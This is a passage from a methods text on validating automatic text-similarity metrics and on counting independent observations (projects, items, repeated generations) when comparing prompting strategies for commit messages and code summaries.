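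The same metric would still be poor at choosing between two similar prompts. If their true difference in quality is 0.05, the error in the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of about 0.21, and the metric favours the better prompt only about 59% of the time. The correlation of 0.96 comes from the large gaps between good and bad systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* reports a similar pattern in real data, citing a 2020 study in which Mathur and colleagues found that correlations weakened among the best translation systems and among systems of similar quality.

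A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose one prompt leads the model to copy a project's stock phrases, and this copying raises every score by 0.3. As the sample grows, the evidence that this prompt scores higher will become stronger, even if its texts are slightly worse.

Validation studies also tend to correlate metric scores with human ratings across different inputs, so part of the correlation may come from the inputs. For a trivial code change, almost any message will be both good and close to the reference. A paired comparison removes these differences in difficulty, along with the correlation they produce. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 across commits might therefore not show which of two messages for the same commit is better.

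### How large a difference has to be

Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, studied how closely differences in metric scores reflect differences that people perceive. They recruited 226 annotators to rate one-sentence summaries of Java methods. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) explain in *Out of the BLEU* that five models summarized 383 methods and that annotators gave each summary an overall rating from 0 to 100.

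Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Roy and colleagues built synthetic models by replacing a percentage of one model's summaries with summaries from other models that people had rated higher or lower. The 100 synthetic models and five originals form 5,460 pairs. They grouped the pairs by the size of the difference in score and checked, within each group, whether pairs that differed significantly on the metric also differed significantly in human ratings.

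Differences below 1.5 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) were not statistically significant on any metric. Below two points, a higher score did not reliably mean better summaries. Between two and five points, METEOR and chrF were highly reliable, but corpus-level BLEU was not. BLEU also had the highest rate of false alarms for differences of every size.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov applied the method to generated program code and got different thresholds. For one-line answers to Python questions, none of six metrics was reliable for differences below five points. For longer pieces of code with a rigid layout, two points were enough. A researcher therefore can't assume that a two-point threshold holds for other kinds of text, such as commit messages or requirements.

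They also explain why equal averages can hide unequal quality. One model had to join the strings a, b and c, and produced `set(['a','b','b'])`, which is useless but has a BLEU score of 48.09. A model that always gave such answers would average about 50, as would a model whose answers were perfect half the time and scored zero otherwise. Most users would prefer the second model.

Synthetic models are mixtures of existing summaries, so they don't reproduce the consistent change in length, format or phrasing that a new prompt can cause. Ren and colleagues' past-commit prompt raised GPT-5.5's BLEU by 5.84 points and METEOR by 5.33, more than any threshold in these two studies, even though it lowered human ratings. A difference above five points therefore doesn't establish that quality improved, though one below two points is still a good reason for doubt.

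### Similarity and quality in human ratings

Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, asked people separately about quality and about similarity to the reference. Thirty professional Java programmers each assessed summaries of 210 methods. For each method, they first saw the code with either the original summary or one generated by an older neural network, and rated its accuracy, completeness and conciseness. They then saw the other summary and rated how similar the two were. These are some of the single-text Spearman correlations:

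| Measure | Similarity | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Human rating of similarity | – | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Haque and colleagues recommend Sentence-BERT over BLEU for scoring single summaries. Its advantage is modest, and not all embedding metrics share it, since ROUGE-L did better than BERTScore on similarity.

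The bottom row matters more for choosing metrics. Even the programmers' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with accuracy. Sentence-BERT already reaches 0.52, so a better measure of similarity would add little. Similarity to the references is a limited guide to quality, partly because the programmers found the references less accurate than the generated summaries, though more complete.

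Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, provide newer evidence. They sampled 400 commits from Python and Java projects and had three language models of different sizes generate one message for each. For a fifth of the commits, they told the models to write poor messages, so that quality would vary enough. Six experienced developers then rated from 0 to 4 how well each message captured what had changed and how well it explained why. The developers agreed fairly well, with Spearman correlations above 0.6 for every pair of raters. The metrics did much worse:

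| Metric | What changed | What changed, good references only | Why | Why, good references only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CIDEr | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

METEOR's Kendall coefficient with the "what changed" ratings is 0.31, which means it ranks about 65% of pairs in the same order as the raters. BLEU's is 0.07, or 53 to 54% of pairs. The outputs of two competent prompts would probably differ less in quality than these messages did, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

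The "good references" columns use only the 236 commits whose original message scored at least 2.5 for what changed. Most correlations rose, but METEOR reached only 0.53, so poor references explain only part of the problem. No metric came close to measuring whether a message explains the reason for a change. A study therefore can't use any of these six metrics to test a hypothesis about reasons, such as that adding the bug report helps the model explain them.

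Zeng and colleagues also examined the cases in which METEOR and the raters disagreed most about what changed. In 101 cases a message was in the top 30% for human rating and the bottom 30% for METEOR, and in one case the reverse was true. They sorted the cases by cause, with some in more than one category:

- In 45 cases, the two messages described the same change from different points of view. One programmer wrote "Added hash_create option so hashes can create new threads", while the model listed the parameter and the function call that had changed.
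- In 32 cases, the reference was vague or incomplete, such as "fix a bug".
- In 22 cases, the messages had the same content in different words. "Remove duplicated assignment" and "Remove redundant GcsClient instantiation" share one word.
- In 11 cases, the reference was so detailed that a good shorter message missed much of it.

The ratio of 101 to 1 probably overstates how much METEOR errs in one direction, because part of it is likely due to how the two scales work. The 30% cut-offs more likely refer to score ranges than to ranks. If they were ranks, each group would contain about 120 of the 400 messages, and an overlap of 101 between opposite ends would be hard to reconcile with a positive correlation of 0.42. If they are score ranges, many messages would qualify as highly rated and few would reach a METEOR score of 0.7, so even a good metric on this scale would produce more disagreements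 of the first kind. The four causes are still useful because a researcher can look for them in a new set of references.

Metrics can also be checked against how well people understand the code, rather than against ratings. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) describes an experiment by Stapleton and colleagues in which 45 students and professional developers worked on functions with human-written or generated summaries. Participants did better with the human-written summaries, but the BLEU and ROUGE scores of the generated summaries did not correlate with how well participants understood the code.

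### Accuracy depends on the material

A metric's good result on one kind of text is weak evidence that it will work on another. *The illusion of a perfect metric* collects contradictory findings on ROUGE. One study of news summaries found ROUGE-1 the weakest variant and ROUGE-4 the strongest. Another, with different data, found that ROUGE-1 correlated best with human judgment, and a study of scientific articles favoured ROUGE-3. The choice of raters matters too. In one study of weather forecasts, most metrics agreed better with non-experts than with experts. In summarization, Deutsch and colleagues found wide confidence intervals around metrics' correlations with human judgment, so a small difference between two published correlations may be due to chance.

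Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, measure this variation without human ratings. They deliberately damage a system's output, for example by removing a word, swapping two words or having a language model introduce an error. The damaged version is almost certainly worse, so the right order is known in advance. Local accuracy is the share of cases where the metric scores the original higher, calculated separately for each context, such as the output of one translation system.

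The accuracy of every translation metric tested changed significantly from one system to another. The metrics' ranking changed too, so the best metric for one system was not always the best for the next. In speech recognition, where an input usually has one correct transcript, accuracy still varied, but the metrics mostly kept their ranking. Commit messages and summaries are like translations in that many outputs are acceptable.

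For translation, accuracy was low for poor texts and rose with quality, because damage to a good sentence is easy to detect, while one more error in a bad sentence makes little difference. This is consistent with the finding that metrics struggle with the best systems, since two prompts that both give good texts differ in subtler ways than a text and its damaged copy. High local accuracy is therefore a minimum requirement for a metric. The type of damage also matters. ROUGE-1, for example, ignores word order, so it can never detect a swap. Deviyani and Diaz therefore applied four randomly selected kinds of damage to each translation.

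### Testing metrics before the experiment

Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, tested their metrics before comparing prompts. A user story is a short statement of a software need, in the form "As a [user role], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". They put together 60 pairs of stories: 20 near copies, 20 paraphrases with about half the words changed, and 20 pairs with different meanings. These are the average scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with the difference between the last two groups added:

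| Metric | Near copies | Paraphrases | Different meanings | Paraphrases minus different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-base | 97 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 99 | 96 | 81 | 15 |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa-large | 97 | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 | 5 |

They chose BERTScore with BERT-base because it had the widest gap. They then classified scores of 0.9 or more as faithful, 0.66 to 0.9 as adequate paraphrases, and 0.65 or less as different in meaning.

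Few studies check their metrics, and this check takes perhaps a day, but it has three weaknesses. First, a gap in points doesn't show how well a metric separates the groups, because that also depends on how much the scores vary within each group. RoBERTa-large's scores fall in a narrow range, so it may separate the groups as well as BERT-base does. Second, the thresholds are doubtful. Pairs with different meanings averaged 60, so many of them may have scored above 65 and would pass as adequate paraphrases. Third, the changes of meaning were easy to detect. One pair contrasted encrypted storage for security with compression to save space, which differ in most of their important words. The test included no subtle changes, such as replacing "closes" with "opens" in a description of a valve.

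The pairs help to interpret the experiment that followed. With one example in the prompt instead of none, the smallest model's average BERTScore rose from 0.77 to 0.81 for programs of 101 to 200 lines, but fell from 0.83 to 0.81 for programs of up to 100 lines. The four-point gain is about a sixth of the 25-point gap between paraphrases and pairs with different meanings. If every story resembled one of those two groups, roughly one story in six would have moved from the wrong group to the right one. Real stories are more varied, so this is only a rough guide.

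A researcher can repeat the test with stricter material:

1. Take 30 to 50 references of the kind that the study will use, and leave those items out of the main comparison.
2. For each reference, write a near copy, a restatement that keeps the meaning but changes most of the words, and a version with a wrong meaning that changes only a word or two. Useful errors include a negation, an opposite, a different number, and "should" in place of "must".
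3. Add a version that keeps the wording but has a harmless heading or project prefix, to measure the effect of formatting.
4. Ask a second person to judge, without knowing the intention, which versions keep the meaning. Discard the ones on which the two disagree.
5. Score everything with the exact software and settings planned for the study.
6. For each metric, count how often the restatement scores higher than the version with the wrong meaning.

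Counting within each reference avoids the problem of compressed scales and resembles a paired comparison, but it needs enough references. If a metric is right for 15 of 20 references, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 51% to 91%, so the metric might be barely better than guessing. If it is right for 40 of 50, the interval is about 66% to 90%.

The valve sentences and Frias's results suggest that most lexical metrics and many embedding metrics will fail this test. A metric that fails can still support a claim about wording, but not a claim that one strategy conveys the right meaning more often. The researcher should set the passing mark before scoring, because setting it afterwards gives another opportunity to choose a favourable metric.

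### Overlapping metrics and measures without a reference

Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily add more evidence. In the study by Haque and colleagues, the Spearman correlations among BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. If k metrics have an average correlation of r with each other, their average carries about as much information as this number of independent metrics:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

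For these three metrics r is about 0.90, which gives 3 ÷ 2.8, or 1.07, so three significant results would count as little more than one. Sentence-BERT adds more because its correlation with BLEU was only 0.72. These figures are for scores across different methods. For a comparison of prompts, researchers should calculate the correlations between the paired differences in pilot data, because the test will use those differences.

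Mastropaolo and Di Penta studied redundancy on a larger scale. They calculated 40 measures for the summaries that Roy and colleagues' annotators had rated, then repeatedly removed the measure that the others predicted best. They stopped when no remaining measure could be predicted from the others with an R² of 0.8 or more, which left ten. METEOR and chrF were among the 30 removed, although both had done well in the original study. The procedure identifies measures that duplicate others, so it can remove a good measure and keep a poor one. Researchers should use validation results to decide which of several near-duplicates to keep.

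Seven of the ten survivors compare the summary with the reference. Even if their scores don't correlate closely, they share a weakness, as a poor reference misleads all of them at once. The other three ignore the reference and compare the summary with the code. One of these is SIDE, which Mastropaolo and Di Penta developed. It uses a neural network that turns the code and the summary into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, from −1 to 1. The network learned from triplets made up of a Java method, its original summary and an unsuitable summary. Training minimizes a quantity of this form:

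loss = max(0, distance(code, suitable) − distance(code, unsuitable) + margin)

The loss is zero once the unsuitable summary is farther from the code than the suitable one by at least the margin. The training set had 164,923 methods. Most unsuitable summaries were drawn at random from other methods, and some were comments that described less than a quarter of the method's statements.

Mastropaolo and Di Penta then fitted a statistical model to 5,201 human ratings to estimate what each measure adds when the other nine are known. For content adequacy, one more point of SIDE (rescaled to 0–5) multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.63, compared with 1.11 for Sentence-BERT. Neither BLEU-1 nor BERTScore recall detectably improved predictions of any of the four kinds of rating. The model treats the ratings as independent although only 226 people gave them, so its p-values are probably too small.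 However, SIDE's estimate is more than 13 standard errors from zero.

Individual cases show how SIDE and the similarity metrics complement each other. In one, the reference only noted that the method was not yet documented. People gave the generated summary 0.88 out of 1 and SIDE gave it 0.91, but its similarity scores were low. In another, the generated summary was identical to a poor reference, so it got the maximum similarity score but only 0.15 from SIDE. SIDE also made mistakes that the similarity metrics did not, giving 0.87 to a correct but very generic summary and a low score to one that people liked.

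SIDE was trained on Java methods and single-sentence summaries, so there is no reason to trust it for commit messages, which describe a change to the code. A researcher would need to train a similar network on diffs and messages and validate it again. A much simpler measure, c_coeff, came second to SIDE for content adequacy, with an odds ratio of 1.37. It is the share of words in the summary that match a word in the code, allowing one character of difference. It is easy to apply elsewhere, but a prompt that encourages the model to repeat variable names will inflate it. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) proposes language-model judges, which can also work without a reference but need their own validation.

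### From hypothesis to metric

Common practice takes little account of this evidence. Zeng and colleagues list 16 methods for generating commit messages, with the measures used to evaluate each. Thirteen were evaluated automatically, and all thirteen evaluations included BLEU, which had the weakest correlation with ratings of what changed. Eight included METEOR. The relevant studies by Roy, Haque and Mastropaolo are not obscure, since Farjana and colleagues cite them in their review of prompt-driven code summarization.

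Yang and colleagues analyzed papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that authors usually add newer metrics alongside BLEU and ROUGE instead of replacing them. BLEU was designed for machine translation and appears in 81.5% of papers on that task, but it is also the most frequent automatic metric in dialogue generation, where a good reply may share no words with the reference. Yang and colleagues mainly criticize papers for using general-purpose metrics as broad indicators of quality without specifying which aspect of the text the metrics are supposed to measure.

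A better order is to write down the hypothesis first and then look for a measure that could show it to be false. For a study of few-shot prompting and commit messages, the result might look like this:

| Hypothesis about few-shot prompting | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its messages are worded more like the project's own | ROUGE-L or chrF | Says nothing about correctness |
| Its messages convey more of what the programmer's message conveys | METEOR or sentence cosine, whichever does better in the pair test | Poor references and reversed meanings |
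| Its messages describe the change better, whatever the programmer wrote | A reference-free measure validated on diffs, or human raters | Rewards repeated names or generic text |
| Its messages are shorter | Word count | Shorter may mean less complete |

Each property has one measure, because a second measure of the same property would add little information and create another chance of a false positive. If convention calls for several similar metrics, the researcher can report them all but should count their agreement as one finding. Haque and colleagues advise authors to keep reporting corpus-level BLEU so that readers can compare results with earlier work. This is a fair reason to report the score, but it does not make BLEU evidence of quality.

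Choosing a metric for each hypothesis in advance also makes disagreement between metrics easier to interpret. If ROUGE-L rises and a reference-free measure falls, the few-shot messages sound more like the project's own messages but describe the change less well.

The choice of metrics should also depend on the quality of the references. A researcher can first read 50 references and count how many are vague, outdated or wrong. In Zeng and colleagues' sample, 164 of 400 messages written by programmers fell below the cut-off for a good description of what changed. With that many weak references, similarity shouldn't be the only measure of quality. Removing the items with weak references would make the metrics more accurate, but the conclusion would then apply only to changes that programmers had documented well.

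## What counts as one independent observation?

Suppose a researcher compares few-shot and zero-shot prompting on 30 commits from each of ten projects. Each metric yields 300 paired differences, but they may carry far less information than 300 independent observations. The number of observations to count as independent depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

### The claim determines the unit

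A company choosing a prompt for its own ten projects needs to know how the strategies compare on future commits in those projects. If it repeated the study, it would sample new commits from the same ten projects, so each commit counts as one independent observation.

But when a researcher wants to make a claim about open-source projects in general, each project counts as one independent observation, because a repeat of the study would draw new projects as well as new commits. Few-shot prompting may help a lot where commit messages follow a strict convention and hardly at all where they don't. A study of ten projects has only ten independent observations of this variation, no matter how many commits each project contributes.

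Pseudoreplication is the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits Hurlbert with formally describing this error. It also cites Abadie and colleagues for the principle that whether an analysis needs to account for clusters depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatments, not only on whether items in a cluster are correlated.

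### The design effect

The loss of information can be derived in a few lines. Write each paired difference as the overall difference, plus a deviation shared by the whole project, plus a deviation specific to the item. Let τ² be the variance of the project deviations, σ² the variance of the item deviations, and s² = τ² + σ² their total. The correlation between two differences from the same project is then

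r = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

1. The average of m items from one project has variance τ² + σ²/m. Averaging shrinks the item deviations, but every item has the same project deviation, so that part stays.
2. Replacing τ² with r × s² and σ² with (1 − r) × s² turns this into (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r).
3. The average of m independent items would have variance s²/m. The ratio of the two variances is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r.
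4. Averaging over several projects of equal size divides both variances by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change.

For ten projects of 30 items with r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 differences carry about as much information as 300 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 44 independent ones. A test that treats all 300 as independent underestimates the standard error (the typical size of the random error in the mean difference) by a factor of √6.8 ≈ 2.6. If the strategies did not differ on average across projects, that test would report a significant difference about 45% of the time instead of 5%.

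Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, found almost the same error rate with real data. The study compared prompting strategies for text classification. To test the statistics, Bodner took real paired differences and randomly either kept or flipped the signs of all the differences in each class, so that the average effect was zero but the classes still differed. Intervals that treated items as independent excluded zero 38 to 46% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

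Sampling more commits from the same ten projects can't fix this. With 300 commits per project instead of 30, the 3,000 differences would be equivalent to 49 independent ones, and the limit for ten projects is 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. Spreading the original 300 commits over 100 projects, with three from each, would make their differences equivalent to 214 independent ones.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated the correlation for two sets of tasks with right or wrong answers. It was about 0.74 among variants of the same school mathematics template, but only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software repository. Both figures describe the scores of single systems. Paired differences in similarity could have a lower correlation, because pairing removes whatever makes a project hard for both strategies. They could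 also have a higher one, for instance if a prompt copies phrases that some projects use constantly. Researchers can estimate r from their own differences:

r = (B − W) ÷ (B + (m − 1) × W)

Here B is m times the variance of the project averages, and W is the average variance within projects. With only ten projects, the estimate is rough.

Even a small correlation matters when one project supplies many items. Ren and colleagues took 363 of their commits from Spark. If r were 0.037, close to Qiu's figure for repositories, those commits would provide roughly as much information about projects in general as 25 commits from 25 different projects. Even with more Spark commits, the equivalent number would never exceed 27.

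A single formula covers both kinds of claim. If a study includes J of the K projects that its claim is about, with m items from each, the variance of the mean difference is roughly

(1 − J/K) × τ²/J + σ²/(J × m)

For the company, J equals K and the first term is zero. For a claim about thousands of projects, J/K is close to zero and the first term usually dominates. Suppose few-shot prompting scores 2 BLEU points higher on average, the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, and r is 0.2, so that τ² is 20 and σ² is 80. The standard error for the ten projects is 0.52, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.0. The standard error for projects in general is 1.51, and the interval runs from about −1.4 to 5.4. We can therefore conclude that few-shot prompting scores higher on average in these ten projects, but not that it does so in projects in general.

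### Averaging, resampling and modelling

The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each project and test the ten averages. The signed-rank test, for instance, would then rank ten project differences instead of 300 item differences. Averaging needs no estimate of r, because the spread of the averages already reflects both kinds of variation. It does assume that the projects are independent, which forks of the same code base are not. The test also makes its own assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

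Grouping test items helps only if the groups follow the real clusters. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) describes software that lets users choose how many test items make up one evaluation unit. To compare translation systems, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the sentences and scored them in groups of 15. If a researcher did this with commits, every group would mix several projects, and different groups would still share deviations from the same projects.

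Zhu and colleagues also point out that the standardized effect size depends on the size of the unit. In the BLEU example, a difference of 2 points is 0.2 standard deviations of the item differences but 0.42 standard deviations of the project averages. A standardized effect size therefore means little unless the researcher names the unit. The raw difference is 2 BLEU points with either unit.

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulating repeats of the study:

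1. Draw ten projects at random from the ten in the study, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep everything that belongs to each drawn project: all its items, under all strategies and metrics.
3. Recalculate the mean differences.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The second step preserves the pairing. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) also preserves it when resampling groups of study participants, using each of 50,000 resamples for all comparisons. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) scores every model on the same draw of prompts.

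A cluster bootstrap assumes that the projects are independent and that there are enough of them to represent the population. With ten projects and roughly normal averages, its interval is about 18% too narrow, and false positives occur about 10% of the time instead of 5%. In Bodner's test, resampling whole classes gave a false-positive rate of 8.5 to 8.8%. The wild-cluster bootstrap, a variant that keeps every cluster and multiplies its deviations by random weights, kept the rate at about 5%. After rechecking 25 earlier positive results, Bodner downgraded ten, mostly because they held only when items were resampled.

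The method becomes unreliable with very few projects. Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from different numbers of repositories and checked how often a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the score on all 500 tasks. The interval contained that score in 91% of draws with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and none with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same repository. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a comparison of system prompts, describes its cluster bootstrap as unstable below eight groups. *GYROval* cites Cameron and Miller as saying that about 50 clusters are usually needed, although corrections such as Bodner's can work with fewer.

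Researchers can also calculate a clustered standard error directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for paired differences, which is equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over projects of (sum of the project's deviations from the mean difference)²)

where n is the total number of items. If deviations within a project tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and so is the standard error. For the scores of single models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. This formula has the same weakness as the bootstrap when clusters are few.

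A mixed-effects model estimates the overall difference, τ² and σ² together. It can handle projects of different sizes and include other influences, such as diff length. However, it assumes that the project deviations come from one distribution, usually a normal one, and are unrelated to project size. With few projects, the estimate of τ² is unreliable and the standard error needs a small-sample correction.

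The most damaging mistake is to model the raw scores with only a random intercept for each project. The intercept lets some projects score higher than others under both strategies, but pairing already accounts for that. The model still assumes that the strategies differ by the same amount in every project, so its results are close to those of the item-level analysis. A model of raw scores also needs a random slope, which lets the effect of the strategy vary between projects.

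### Projects of unequal size

Suppose one of the ten projects supplies 210 commits and the other nine supply ten each. Few-shot prompting scores 1 point lower in the large project and 3 points higher in each small one. The average difference is +0.2 over commits and +2.6 over projects. A mixed-effects model with between-project variance τ² = 20 and within-project variance σ² = 80 gives about +2.5. It weights each project by 1 ÷ (τ² + σ²/m), where m is the project's number of commits, so the large project counts only about 1.4 times as much as a small one.

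A company that wants the best average result over all its commits should weight projects by their number of commits, while a researcher interested in a typical project should count projects equally. On Qiu's programming tasks, drawing repositories with equal probability gave an average score 3 to 4 percentage points lower than averaging over all tasks.

The choice also affects precision. For the average over commits, the design effect becomes

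1 + (Σm²/n − 1) × r

where Σm² is the sum of the squared project sizes. In the example this is 30.8, so the 300 commits are worth about ten independent ones. If projects count equally, they are worth about 37. Equal weighting has its own cost, since a project with two commits counts as much as one with 200 although its average is much noisier. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by sampling the same number of commits from each project. They should choose the weights before they see the scores, because the two averages can point in opposite directions.

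### More rows from the same items

Running several models on the same commits increases the number of rows but not the number of commits. Ren and colleagues tested four model settings on 1,061 commits, so each comparison of two prompts on one metric has 4,244 paired differences. The four differences for each commit share the same diff, issue and reference, so a vague reference affects all four.

For a claim about these models only, a researcher can test each one separately or average their differences within each commit. For a claim about language models in general, the researcher would need to treat the models as a sample too. *GYROval* reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level have false-positive rates of 8 to 12%. The effect of a prompt can also depend on the model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026)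 attributes about 12% of the variance in the originality of responses to interactions between model and prompt.

Scores from several metrics can't be pooled as extra observations either, because they measure the same text. Each metric needs its own analysis, with the project or item as the unit.

Reworded inputs are a less obvious case of dependent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases. It treats the 180 prompts as 30 units and resamples whole questions, because the answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated.

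The few-shot examples are easy to forget because they don't appear as rows in the data. If every prompt contains the same three examples, the study has tested only one set of examples, no matter how many commits it includes. To claim that few-shot prompting works with examples chosen in a certain way, a researcher needs to test several such sets and check how much the difference between prompting strategies varies across them.

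### Repeated generations

Most language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different commit message each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of items:

total variance = variance of the items' expected scores + average variance of the outputs for one item

The same equation holds for paired differences. Averaging several outputs per item reduces only the second part.

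Wang measured prediction noise and data noise for many pairs of models on tests with right or wrong answers. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for p to fall below 0.05 without pairing or averaging. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

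In another comparison, on SWE-bench Verified, Wang averaged the results of five successive training checkpoints of each model. The difference between the models rose from 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant, to 3.5. Wang did not study similarity scores, so these figures may not carry over to them, and they do not account for clustering.

A researcher who enters every output into the test as a separate row overstates the number of independent observations. Five generations for each of 300 commits would give 1,500 rows, but the five outputs for a commit share everything that makes it easy or hard. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when models rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a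 prompt, its paraphrases and all its outputs as one unit, and notes that counting each row separately in one of its measurements would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

A safe order is to score every output against the reference, average the scores for each strategy within each item, and then subtract one strategy's average from the other's. Pairing the first few-shot output with the first zero-shot output adds nothing, because the numbering is arbitrary. For a claim about new projects, the next step is to average the item differences within each project. Wu and colleagues repeated each setting five times and reported the mean, which reduces prediction noise in the same way as averaging within items.

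How much extra outputs help depends on the claim. In the BLEU example, suppose that 60 of the 80 units of variance within projects come from prediction noise. Generating ten outputs per item under each strategy would lower the standard error from 0.52 to 0.29 for a claim about these ten projects. For a claim about projects in general, it would lower the standard error only from 1.51 to 1.44, because the differences between projects remain, so the money would be better spent on adding projects.

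Setting the model to always choose its most likely words does not have the same effect as averaging outputs. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, it removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions. It also changes the model's behaviour, so the results describe a setting that users may not choose. Averaging also has a drawback, because with enough outputs even a trivial difference on a fixed set of items becomes statistically significant.

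### Twelve topics in 108 cells

A study can quickly accumulate numbers that are not independent. For example, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) is a reanalysis that examined the claim that language models give very similar responses to open-ended requests. It also tested whether different wording makes the responses more varied. Fifteen models wrote metaphors about 12 topics, such as time, love and food, using a plain instruction and five alternatives, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for unexpected imagery. With 50 responses for each combination of model, topic and instruction, this produced 54,000 responses.

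Diversity is a property of a set of responses, so a single response can't be the unit of observation. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated three embedding-based measures of diversity at three scales: within models, between models and across all models' responses pooled. With twelve topics, this gives 108 cells in which to compare each alternative with the plain instruction. Diversity was higher with the alternative in 79.6 to 91.7% of the cells, depending on the alternative.

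The 108 cells are not independent, because they reuse the same 12 topics and the three measures often describe the same responses. If they were, even the least successful alternative, with 86 wins, would have a p-value below one in a billion on a sign test, which counts only how often one side wins. To avoid treating them as independent, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a separate sign test over the 12 topics for each combination of alternative, measure and scale. With 12 topics, a one-sided sign test can give a p-value no smaller than 1 ÷ 2¹², or about 0.00024. Within models and in the pooled responses, 25 of the 30 tests reached this minimum, which means that the alternative won in every topic.

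Separate tests also showed that the poet prompt beat the plain instruction in only one of 12 topics on one measure of the differences between models, a failure that does not show in the overall percentages. On the other two scales, the three measures ranked the six prompts almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.83, so their agreement there is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

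The same care applies to a follow-up test, in which a language model labelled the main idea of each response in two separate samples. Under the poet prompt, the most common idea became less dominant in 23 of 24 combinations of topic and sample and tied in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues tested each sample separately over its 12 topics, rather than counting 24 observations, and obtained p-values of 0.0005 and 0.001.

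Testing over topics treats the topics as a sample, but the researchers chose them rather than drawing them at random. Extending the result to other topics therefore requires judging that these 12 are typical. The 15 models are fixed in this analysis and come from three companies, so the p-values are not evidence about how models from other companies would respond to the same prompts.

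## How does a paired test decide between two strategies?

A paired test starts from the differences between two strategies on the same projects. It then calculates how often differences this lopsided would arise if the two strategies were interchangeable. Invented data for eight projects, A to H, show how this works. Each ROUGE-L score is the average over a project's commits, multiplied by 100:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
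|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22 | 35 | 26 | 41 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Few-shot | 28 | 39 | 29 | 46 | 20 | 37 | 44 | 33 |
| Paired difference | +6 | +4 | +3 | +5 | +2 | +7 | −1 | +8 |

Few-shot prompting is ahead in seven of the eight projects and by 4.25 points on average. For a claim about projects in general, the sample size is eight, no matter how many commits each project contributes. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) treats machine-learning experiments the same way, with each data set supplying one difference.

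### What pairing removes

The zero-shot scores range from 18 to 45, so a gain of 4.25 points looks small beside the variation between projects. But most of that variation affects both strategies and cancels in the differences. The formula for the variance of a difference shows how much this helps:

Var(few − zero) = Var(few) + Var(zero) − 2 × r × SD(few) × SD(zero)

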